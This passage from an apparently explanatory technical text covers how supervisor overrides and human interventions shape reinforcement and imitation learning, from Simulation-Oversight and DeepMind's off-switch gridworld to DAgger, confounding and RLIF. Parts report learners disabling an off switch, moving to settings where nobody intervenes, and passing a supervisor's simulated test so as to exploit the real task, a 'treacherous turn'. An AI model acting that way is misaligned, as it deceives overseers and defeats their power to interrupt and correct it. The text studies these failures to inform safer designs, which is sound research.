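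Kenton and colleagues also question the general method of classifying incentives from a diagram, and name Langlois and Everitt's paper among its applications. The same diagram can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether other parts of the system also adapt. Kenton and colleagues think the method is reliable only if nothing except the learner's decision rules adapts. A supervisor who adjusts the overrides to the learner's policy appears to break that condition. Their criticism affects the classification of incentives, but not the results about which policy each objective selects, because those results follow from the equations.

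### A supervisor who simulates the policy

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment, Simulation-Oversight, that shows all these differences. The learner first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the other. It can then complete the task properly, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3, and aborting gives −3.

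When the learner reaches the real task, the supervisor runs the learner's policy in simulation. If the simulated action is to exploit, the supervisor forces the learner to abort the real task, whatever it was about to do there. The supervisor never interferes with a simulated task.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, for ten million steps per run. All 100 runs of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The undiscounted returns below follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten slip.

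| Policy | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Complete | Complete | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |

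No algorithm ended with the honest policy. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with it because they broke ties between untried actions in a fixed order that happened to produce it. Their returns were close to 2 at first, but training lowered them.

Q-learning got worse because exploration occasionally exposed it to the reward for exploiting the real task. It chose at random a tenth of the time, so in about one simulation in fifteen it did something other than exploit, and the supervisor let the real action go ahead. Exploiting then earned a reward of 3, compared with 2 for completing the task. The log recorded forced aborts as aborts, so they did not lower the value of exploiting.

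Empirical Sarsa made the same mistake within the real task. But its estimate of the real task's value included the aborts, so it chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. We would expect an agent with a state incentive to avoid supervision in this way.

Evolution strategies needed far more data but found the policy with the highest return. This policy completes the task in simulation, where a slip brings a penalty of 1. It therefore passes the supervisor's test and can exploit the real task. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a kind of "treacherous turn", in which the learner performs well under test to gain freedom elsewhere. They say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low returns, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

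That advantage would disappear without the supervisor's overrides, and the policy that Q-learning learned would exploit the real task freely and earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The experiment used a handmade environment with three decision states, so it shows that the four objectives can produce these behaviours, but not how often they would occur in larger systems.

### Overrides that depend on the whole policy

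A supervisor can count as part of an induced environment if it reacts only to the current state and proposal. In Simulation-Oversight, the supervisor's response also depends on how the policy behaves in simulation. Proposing to exploit the real task earns a reward of 3 if the policy completes the task in simulation and −3 if it exploits there, so no single expected reward for that state and action can cover both cases.

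In an MDP, an action's value depends only on the current state and what can follow it. The real task ends the episode, so the simulation never follows it. Yet changing the policy's behaviour in the simulation changes the outcome of the real task, so no MDP with these states and actions has the same outcomes.

Having Q-learning store proposed actions instead wouldn't solve the problem. Every proposal in the real task would usually lead to an abort, so the learner would assign that task a low value whatever it did there. In the simulation, exploiting would still earn a reward of 1 and completing the task 0. The learner would therefore choose the simulation and exploit it, for a return of 0.6. It would never learn that completing the simulated task makes the real one available, because its updates for the simulation include no rewards from the real task.

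If designers add the policy itself to the state, the problem becomes a single choice among complete policies, each with an average return, because the policy stays the same throughout an episode. Evolution strategies treat every problem this way, so they can solve this one, but they make no use of the environment's step-by-step structure. A table with k actions in each of n states allows kⁿ deterministic policies, which is 27 here but more than a million with ten states and four actions.

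### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues tested interruption and self-inflicted damage in two of their *gridworlds*, small environments where the learner moves one square at a time. Each has a visible reward that the learner trains on and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. Reaching the goal adds 50 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

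In the off-switch environment, the direct route to the goal passes through a square where the learner has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck until the episode ends. The learner can disable this interruption by taking a detour to press a button. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42 if no interruption occurs, while the detour takes 12 steps and returns 38. With Leike and colleagues' step limit, an interrupted episode returns about −100. The direct route therefore returns 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29 on average, so a reward maximiser gains 67 points by pressing the button. The hidden score counts only uninterrupted episodes, so the direct route scores 4 points higher on that measure.

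In the whisky-and-gold environment, the learner can drink a flask of whisky on the way to the gold. Drinking it gives an extra reward of 5, but afterwards 90 per cent of the learner's actions are random, so the learner takes much longer to reach the gold. The desired behaviour is to walk around the flask.

DeepMind's blog post about these tests, *Specifying AI safety problems*, reports that A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy extension of deep Q-learning, went straight to the goal. Leike and colleagues trained both for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

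Langlois and Everitt later ran their four algorithms on similar environments. They shrank the whisky grid and, because wandering loses less reward on a small grid, made the random moves lead mostly away from the gold.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

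The algorithms that leave the off-switch alone also drink the whisky. Q-learning values each state by its best action, so it ignores possible interruptions and treats the whisky as 5 points with no downside. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies include the later overrides in their estimates, so they avoid both the whisky and the interruption. The final policies were consistent across runs, although some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth during training on the off-switch task, probably because of a fixed learning rate.

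To get both right, designers have to treat the two kinds of override differently. They can log the executed action when a supervisor interrupts and the proposed action when the learner is drunk. The random moves then count as an effect of being drunk, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. The designers have to know in advance which overrides the learner should ignore.

Smaller details of an algorithm can also change what it ignores. Leike and colleagues switched off Rainbow's multi-step returns, which add up several steps of actual reward before using an estimate of later reward. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky because its updates included the results of drunken moves.

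Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models text versions of these gridworlds without telling them the goal or the rules. Each episode lasted at most 50 steps.

| Model | Off switch, hidden score | Off switch, visible reward | Whisky and gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.92 | −46.55 | 43.81 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.77 | −33.36 | 47.87 |
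| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.41 | −8.92 | 45.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.27 | −1.64 | 44.17 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking's hidden score is close to the 42 points for the direct route, but its good behaviour was accidental. It misidentified the interruption square as an object to collect, and when it got stuck there, it inferred that the object "must have been picked up". The GPT models' visible rewards suggest that they seldom reached the goal, since an episode that never reaches it scores −50. Their low scores are therefore not evidence that they avoided interruption.

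All four models did well on the whisky and gold task, where Çağatan and Zhao estimate the best score at about 45. GPT-5-mini's higher average may mean it sometimes drank the whisky and still reached the gold. The models weren't trained on these tasks, so their scores reflect how they read the grid, not what they learned from overrides. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but on other gridworlds.

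### Policy gradients when some steps belong to someone else

Let w be the policy's parameters and J the expected return that a policy-gradient method is designed to increase. Suppose the gate chooses who acts based only on the state, before the learner proposes an action. The probability of a trajectory is then a product with three factors per step, for the gate's choice, the action and the transition. The action's factor is π_w(a|s) when the learner acts and m(a|s) when the second controller does.

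Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to w removes every term that doesn't contain w. Only the learner's own steps remain:

∇J = E[ Σ_{t in L} ∇log π_w(a_t|s_t) · G_t ]

L is the set of steps where the learner acted. Ignoring discounting, G_t is the total reward from step t to the end of the episode. It excludes earlier rewards because the action at step t cannot affect them.

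The second controller's steps add no terms to the policy gradient, but the rewards that follow them still count in the return G_t. If the second controller corrects the learner's mistakes late in an episode, those mistakes still get credit for the rewards that follow. Language-model training works the same way when it masks text from outside sources.

If the gate depends on the proposed action u_t, dropping the second controller's steps is no longer correct, because the parameters influence every step through u_t, even when the supervisor rejects it. The sum must include ∇log π_w(u_t|s_t) for all steps, so that each rejected proposal is credited with the return that followed its replacement. This gives the gradient for the induced environment, and computing it requires a log of the proposals.

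The one-step example shows what goes wrong with a log of executed actions alone. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of proposing the risky, moderate and safe actions. The expected return is J = 2.8p + 4q + r, so the correct gradient is

∇J = 2.8∇p + 4∇q + ∇r

Now suppose the program treats every executed action as the learner's own. It sees the risky action with probability 0.2p, the moderate one with probability q and the safe one with probability r + 0.8p. Since ∇log p = ∇p/p, the expected update is

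0.2p · 10 · ∇p/p + q · 4 · ∇q/q + (r + 0.8p) · 1 · ∇r/r = 2∇p + 4∇q + (1 + 0.8p/r)∇r

The weight on the safe action contains p/r, so the less often the learner proposes that action, the more strongly each replacement pushes the policy towards it. The table compares ways of assigning credit when p is 0.6, q is 0.3 and r is 0.1.

| What the update credits | Weight on risky | Weight on moderate | Weight on safe | Problem it solves |
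|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposed action | 2.8 | 4 | 1 | The task with the supervisor |
| Every executed action, uncorrected | 2 | 4 | 5.8 | Neither |
| Only proposals that went ahead | 2 | 4 | 1 | Neither |
| Every executed action, reweighted | 10 | 4 | 1 | The task without the supervisor |

If the policy has one adjustable score per action and turns the scores into probabilities (a softmax policy), the correct update makes the safe action less likely. The uncorrected update makes it more likely, even though that action earns the lowest reward.

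The bias also remains when there is nothing to learn. If all three actions gave a reward of 1, the correct expected update would be zero, because the probabilities sum to one and ∇p + ∇q + ∇r = 0. The uncorrected update would still move probability from the risky action to the safe one, making the learner imitate the supervisor. If all three gave a reward of −1, it would move probability from the safe action to the risky one.

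The reweighted version multiplies each update by the learner's probability of the executed action divided by the system's probability of executing it. This ratio is p/0.2p = 5 for the risky action and 0.1/0.58, or about 0.17, for the safe one. In a task with several steps, the later rewards also come from supervised behaviour, so the correction has to multiply the ratios for those steps too, and the product can vary enormously from one trajectory to the next.

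Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a problem with three actions, which give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The system executes each action with a probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), so it most often executes the action that the learner's policy makes least likely. Because this rule depends on the policy's probabilities, designers could treat it as part of the environment only by defining the learner's action as the whole list of probabilities.

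Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the action with the highest reward and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the two better actions and would earn −0.54, less than any of the others. Langlois and Everitt left it to future work to describe precisely what REINFORCE optimises.

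## What data partly produced by someone else can teach

Whatever objective a learner has, it can only estimate the value of an action from results that appear in its data, and a second controller changes which results those are. Suppose that a car can hold its course, steer gently or steer sharply, and that it has not yet learned to steer sharply. A safety driver takes over whenever the car is at the edge of its lane and proposes to hold its course. A thousand steps might leave this log:

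| State | Executed action | Steps chosen by the learner | Steps chosen by the driver | Results in the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of lane | Hold course | 800 | 0 | Yes |
| Middle of lane | Steer gently | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Middle of lane | Steer sharply | 0 | 0 | No |
| Edge of lane | Steer gently | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Edge of lane | Steer sharply | 0 | 80 | Yes |
| Edge of lane | Hold course | 0 | 0 | No |
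| Off the road | Any | 0 | 0 | No |

*Coverage* is the extent to which data include the states and actions that a learner needs to evaluate. The driver improved coverage by showing that a sharp turn brings the car back from the edge, which the learner might have taken a long time to discover. But because the driver turned, the data don't show what happens if the car holds its course there. It might roll onto firm grass or into a ditch. The log would be the same in either case, so no algorithm can distinguish the two from the recorded transitions, however many there are.

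If the log stores executed actions, Q-learning never updates its value for holding course at the edge. If that value starts at 0 and the other actions there have negative values, the learner will keep proposing to hold course and the driver will keep overriding it. The inflated value also makes the estimated value of drifting to the edge too high.

### Small mistakes in unfamiliar states

A learner can also copy the second controller instead of estimating values. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. When the policy then acts alone, a small mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. This difference between the states in training and those in use is called *distribution shift*.

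*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares how quickly such errors can add up under two kinds of training. Suppose a task has T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The learner's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the bound is 10, whereas 100 unconnected decisions at that rate would produce only 0.1 mistakes on average.

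Errors can grow this fast when, for example, a learner predicts each digit in a sequence of zeros and ones from the one before. A mistake makes every later digit wrong until a second mistake cancels it. At the same error rate, a formula that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen gives about 4.7 wrong digits in a sequence of 100.

The better bound measures ε in the states that the learner itself visits. Let J be the expected total cost of a policy. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Then

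J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The proof compares runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Giving the learner one more step makes a difference only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then it adds at most u. Replacing all T of the expert's steps this way adds at most uTε.

If the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If u is 3, the example's bound falls from 10 to 0.3. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

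DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the data that this bound requires:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task, with the expert choosing a random share of the actions if the designers wish.
3. The expert labels every state visited with the action it would have taken.
4. The learner retrains on all the labels collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

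The linear guarantee requires that some policy available to the learner match the expert's labels well across all rounds. The retraining method must also have *no regret*, meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues ensure this by assuming a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. The expert's average share of control must approach zero over the rounds, and the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited data in each round. The guarantee applies to the best policy from any round, which may not be the last.

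In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a cloned policy kept falling off the track no matter how many laps of expert driving it trained on, because the laps were nearly identical. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the policy no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its data had no examples of getting free.

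In the Mario experiment, DAgger did slightly better when the expert kept some control after the first round of data collection. Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage when the expert's share of control halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional actions freed Mario from places where he was stuck, so the data included more varied situations.

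### Letting the human decide when to take over

DAgger asks a human to label actions without giving them full control. In a car, if the system ignores the human's steering at random moments, the wheel seems to respond late, and the human may overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the human take over when the car enters an unsafe situation and keep control until it is safe again. It adds only the human's actions during these takeovers to the training data.

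Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each policy started with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving, then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, DAgger became less stable in the later rounds, as the learner gained more control. They suspect that the delayed response had made the human's labels worse.

"HG-DAgger: Interactive Imitation Learning with Human Experts" also reports tests of the methods on a real car with simulated obstacles. Over roughly a kilometre of driving each, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. According to the paper, this was too little driving for the differences to be statistically meaningful.

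Takeovers give better labels but cover fewer states. The human labels the recovery but not the stretch before it, when the learner was making its mistakes. Ross and colleagues' linear bound therefore doesn't apply directly, because it depends on the learner's error in all the states it visits. The method also needs a human who can recognise danger and react quickly.

HG-DAgger gives some indication of where the data are thin. It trains several networks, uses their disagreement as a measure of doubt, and sets a threshold at the average doubt during the later takeovers. When Kelly and colleagues started the simulated car in states above the threshold, it collided about 12 times as often per metre as when they started it in states below.

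Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) write in *MILE* that takeover methods usually train only on the steps where the human intervened. Their method also learns from the steps where the human chose not to intervene.

### Two learners, one of them passive

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a learner can do well if another controller produces all its data. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

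Their version paired two deep Q-learning networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The active learner played an Atari game, and both networks trained on the data it generated, using the same batches in the same order. The passive learner played only during evaluation. Training lasted 200 million steps, and they repeated the experiment on 57 games.

The passive learner generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two learners preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states, on average across the games. In about 12 games, the passive learner greatly overestimated some action values, and the errors kept growing.

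In another version, the researchers trained one learner, froze a copy of it and used the copy to generate new data. The original then trained passively on that data. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though the data came from the policy it started with.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the passive learner's disadvantage |
|---|---|
| Both learners train towards the same target values | Slightly smaller |
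| The active learner takes more random actions | Smaller |
| The game sometimes ignores an action and repeats the last one | Little change |
| The passive learner makes more updates on the same data | Larger |
| Both networks are wider | Smaller |
| Both networks are deeper | Larger |
| The passive learner trains only its final layer | Almost none |
| 10 to 20 per cent of the data comes from the passive learner's own play | Much smaller |
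| Half of the data comes from the passive learner's own play | None |

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to poor coverage combined with neural networks' tendency to generalise. The data mostly show the actions that the active learner prefers, so the passive learner's network has to guess the values of the others. If it guesses too high, it chooses a bad action when it plays, but the result never enters its data. An active learner can make the same error, but it then tries the action and corrects its estimate. Using estimated values as training targets made the errors larger, but performance also collapsed when the researchers trained the network directly on observed returns.

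A car whose driver does most of the driving is in a similar position to the passive learner. But the result for 10 to 20 per cent doesn't mean that the car can learn well from controlling only a tenth of its steps, because the passive learner's own data came from games it played without help. A safety driver takes over at the steps where the car's mistakes would have had the clearest consequences.

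### Importance weights

Reweighting can correct for data that include the right actions in the wrong proportions. The earlier policy-gradient example divided the learner's probability of an executed action, π(a|s), by the system's probability of executing it, b(a|s). The *importance weight* of a trajectory is the product of these ratios over all its steps. Multiplying each trajectory's return by its weight and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the learner's expected return when acting alone, as long as overrides depend only on recorded information and the system has some chance of executing any action the learner might choose.

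This can correct the bias in the earlier gambling example, where the system deleted interrupted episodes. If the supervisor interrupts 99 per cent of the bad outcomes, each remaining one gets a weight of 100 to account for itself and the 99 that are missing. Weighting fails if the supervisor interrupts all of them, because the data then contain no bad outcomes to weight.

The drawback is *variance*, meaning estimates from different samples can be very far apart. Suppose the learner always proposes the same action in a given state, and at each step the supervisor has a 20 per cent chance of replacing it with an action the learner would never take. Any trajectory with an override has a weight of 0, and every other trajectory has a weight of 1.25 raised to the power of the number of steps.

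| Steps in the task | Trajectories without an override | Weight of each | Expected number in 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.25 | 800 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 9.3 | 107 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 87 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | about 70,000 | 0.014 |

For a task with T steps, the variance of the weight is 1.25ᵀ − 1. At 50 steps, nearly every sample of 1,000 trajectories gives an estimate of 0, and the rest give very large estimates.

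Designers can cap the importance weights, but this biases the estimate towards the results under supervision. They can also weight each reward using only the steps up to that point, which helps most with early rewards. One-step Q-learning doesn't need a product of probability ratios, but it has to estimate the values of actions that nobody tried. Human supervisors don't report the probability that they will intervene, so the system has to estimate that too.

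### How people actually intervene

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that the probability that a person intervenes depends on more than the current state and action. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing about 200,000 transitions, about 40,000 of them from interventions. The estimated value of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. They tended to intervene after the robot had made no progress for several steps, so a gate that uses only the current step gives the wrong weights.

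The people's corrections were also worse than their full demonstrations, and often differed from what the robot finally learned. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the robot had found a good way to grasp it from the right. Copying every correction could therefore train the robot toward two different strategies.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as suggestions about what to explore, adding a bonus to the reward for each intervention step. With a single value estimate, the bonus would spread back to earlier steps and reward the mistakes that caused the human to intervene. They therefore keep a separate estimate based only on the task reward, and use it to value everything that follows the intervention. The bonuses become rarer as the human intervenes less. They report success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than competing methods in simulation and on real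 robots.

### Ice that the camera cannot see

A log can also be misleading because the human knows something that the log doesn't record. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trips are icy. The car's camera cannot detect ice, but its safety driver can feel it through the steering wheel and takes over only on icy trips. The driver crashes on 5 per cent of those trips, and the learner crashes on 1 per cent of the others. The learner would crash on half of the icy trips if it drove them.

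| Trips | Who drove | Number | Crashes | Crashes if the learner had driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | Driver | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Not icy | Learner | 900 | 9 | 9 |
| All | Both | 1,000 | 14 | 59 |

The log records only who drove and whether the car crashed, and the roads look the same on camera. The driver's crash rate is 5 per cent and the learner's is 1 per cent, so the learner appears five times safer. Removing the driver on the basis of this comparison would raise the overall crash rate from 1.4 to 5.9 per cent.

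Ice is a *confounder*, a hidden cause that affects both who drives and whether the car crashes. Collecting more trips would only make the misleading rates more precise. Importance weights don't help either. Based on the log alone, the learner has a 90 per cent chance of driving any trip, so each of its trips gets a weight of 1/0.9. This turns its 9 crashes in 900 trips into 10 in 1,000, and the estimate is still 1 per cent.

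The mistake is to treat seeing that the learner drove as equivalent to making it drive. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a garden sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. Seeing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes is therefore a clue about the rain, but turning it on for ten minutes is not. The notation *do* marks an action imposed from outside:

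P(crash | learner drives) = 1%

P(crash | do(learner drives)) = 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%

Choosing the driver at random would reveal the second figure, but if the learner drove 500 randomly chosen trips, about 50 would be icy, and it would crash on about 25 of those. An ice sensor would be safer and would remove the confounding, but the log would still contain no icy trips driven by the learner. The designers would at least know what was missing and could test the car on a closed track.

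Hidden ice also affects imitation. In HG-DAgger, the human sees the full situation but the learner sees only part of it. If the human takes over only on ice that the learner can't see, the new training data pair ordinary-looking images with driving suited to ice, and the learner may then drive that way on dry roads too.

### Using the other controller's intention

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl show in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* that a person's intention can reveal information about a hidden cause. They study *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. In their example, a casino has two slot machines, and a gambler's preference between them depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine is blinking. The casino uses sensors to detect both conditions and pays less on the machine the gambler is likely to choose.

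| How the gambler chooses | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows their own preference | 15% | 15% |
| Plays a machine assigned at random | 30% | 30% |
| Plays the machine they did not prefer | 45% | 45% |

An inspector who assigns gamblers to two machines at random finds that both pay out 30 per cent of the time, which meets the legal minimum. Standard bandit algorithms estimate the same rates and do no better than random choice. A gambler can do better by noticing which machine they are about to play and choosing the other. The learner therefore needs to estimate each machine's payout separately for each choice the gambler was about to make.

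Bareinboim and colleagues add this rule to Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. In simulations of 1,000 plays, the standard algorithm won about 150 fewer times than the best possible strategy. The shortfall was about 11 wins for a version that recorded the gambler's intention, and about 1 for their full method, which also used data on gamblers who had followed their preferences.

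In the driving example, the useful signal is the driver's wish to take over. If the system recorded that wish and occasionally left the learner in control anyway, it could estimate the learner's crash rate on the trips that worry the driver. The estimate would be 50 per cent, but collecting the data on a public road would be unacceptable. The signal is also available only while the driver is present, so a learner that relies on it to detect ice still needs the driver in the car.

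### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A learner that imitates an expert can also draw false conclusions from its own past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert who knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. But if it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it assigns a probability of one to having found the prize, when the correct probability is still one half.

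They call this a *self-delusion* and distinguish it from the confounding that makes the ice log misleading. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. The expert's choice is evidence of what the expert knew, but the model can learn from its own choice only by seeing the result.

They also tested a game with five options. The best option pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert chooses the best option 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's multiplies the odds that the chosen option is best by 0.6/0.1 = 6 before it sees the result. A loss then multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so the model assigns twice the original odds to an option that just lost. In two of the three runs shown, this model settled on a wrong option. The model that treated its choices as interventions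 mostly chose the best option by the end of all three runs.

When a human driver and a learner share control of a car, the trajectory contains actions chosen by each. The driver may brake early because the road is icy, but the learner's random braking gives no information about the road. A learner that uses its history therefore needs to know who chose each action. Likewise, a language model that continues text partly written by someone else needs to know who wrote each part.

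Ortega and colleagues train such a learner by having it predict the expert's next action and then act for itself. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the learner's loss depends on the probability it gave to that action. This resembles DAgger, but it addresses the bias created by a hidden cause, which remains even if the learner has unlimited data and a perfect model of the expert's behaviour. DAgger, by contrast, becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert.

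### When the expert is no longer available

This training cannot use a fixed set of recordings. If the learner chooses an action that the expert didn't take, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that contains the learner's action doesn't help, because the hidden cause may have been different there. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem and said a solution would need assumptions about the hidden cause.

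*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) offers a solution under strong assumptions. It distinguishes what the expert knows but the learner doesn't, such as the presence of ice, from disturbances that neither can see, such as a gust of wind that affects both the steering and the car's later position. It treats the recorded action as the expert's intended action plus a disturbance.

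The learner can use its history to infer part of what the expert knew. But past disturbances also affect that history, so ordinary cloning learns to copy some of the noise. To separate the two, Shao and colleagues assume that a disturbance is unrelated to anything that happened at least k steps earlier. Let h_t be the history up to step t, a_t the recorded action and π_h the policy they want to learn. That policy must satisfy

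E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

Nothing in the older history should predict the policy's remaining errors. This history acts as an *instrumental variable*, which is related to the current situation but not to the disturbance. The larger k is, the less the older history predicts the current situation, and the harder the policy is to estimate. The designers also need to know k or an upper limit for it.

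In simulated control tasks, the method performed better than earlier causal imitation methods. It aims for the best imitation possible from the learner's own history, but that imitation may still be worse than the expert. For example, a car's history may contain signs of ice if the wheels have already slipped, but not if the car has just reached its first icy bend.

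## Learning from the fact of being corrected

Imitation methods learn from the actions an expert chooses, but the timing of a supervisor's intervention also carries information. Suppose a car enters a bend too fast and its safety driver slams on the brakes. The intervention shows that the car should not have carried on as it was, but the braking is a poor guide to what it should have done instead, because a good driver would have slowed down before the bend.

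*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A supervisor who corrects clumsily may still step in at the right moments.

### Ways to use an intervention

HG-DAgger copies the supervisor's actions and ignores the timing of the interventions. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) also copies actions, but weights them by whether the person had intervened. People controlling a robot arm remotely tended to step in when the robot had trouble entering a bottleneck in the task, and to hand back control once it was through. Their takeovers therefore showed where the difficult part was as well as how to get past it.

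A learner that copies only recoveries may become good at correcting its mistakes without learning to avoid them. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) also uses the steps where the expert does nothing. It treats both intervention and non-intervention as feedback on the state, the action or both, and turns this feedback into constraints on the learner's value estimates. A simple version would require Q(s,a) to be above some threshold when the expert did not intervene, and below it just before the expert intervened. On a driving task, the learner learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert control. However, non-intervention is weak evidence of approval if the expert was not watching.

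*Proxy value propagation* needs no reward from the environment. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) describes how it trains Q to be high for the human's actions and low for the learner's. Value updates then carry these values back to earlier steps. If a human action has a value of 1 and γ is 0.9, an action leading to that state can get a value of up to 0.9, and the action before it up to 0.81. This draws the learner towards situations where it has learned what the human would do. But the mistake that made the human take over also leads to such a situation, so it can receive some of the credit. Q-OIL, which gives the learner a bonus for intervention steps, keeps a separate value estimate to prevent mistakes from getting credit in this way.

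RLIF, short for Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback, uses the timing alone as its reward.

| Method | What it takes from a takeover | What it takes from other steps | What the human has to do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The human's actions, as labels | Nothing | Correct |
| Spencer and colleagues' constraints | Evidence against the learner's last action | Evidence that the learner's actions were acceptable | Choose when to step in |
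| Proxy value propagation | High values for the human's actions, low ones for the learner's | Values carried back from later steps | Correct |
| RLIF | A penalty for the learner's last action | A reward of 0 | Choose when to step in |
| Q-OIL | A bonus for the human's steps | The task reward | Point roughly the right way |

### A penalty for needing help

RLIF repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts while an expert watches. The expert can step in at any time and may keep control for a few steps.
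2. The learner's last action before each intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0.
3. All the steps go into the replay buffer, including the expert's.
4. An off-policy algorithm updates the policy from the buffer.

Suppose entering the bend too fast makes a takeover unavoidable, and the −1 reward arrives three steps later. With γ at 0.9, entering fast has a value of −0.9³, or about −0.73, while slowing down first has a value of 0 if no takeover follows. The car therefore learns to slow down before the bend, even though the driver never demonstrated slowing down.

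This works only if interventions tend to follow bad actions. Luo and colleagues model the expert with the rule

P(intervention | s) = β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here π(s) is the learner's action and π_exp(s) is what the expert would have done. Q_ref represents the expert's judgement of how good each action is, and δ is how much worse the learner's action can be before the expert objects. Luo and colleagues typically set β close to 1. At 0.95, the expert steps in on 95 per cent of the steps where the learner's action is worse by more than δ, and on 5 per cent of the others. The expert can be much better at judging actions (Q_ref) than at choosing them (π_exp), just as a passenger may recognise bad driving without being able to drive well.

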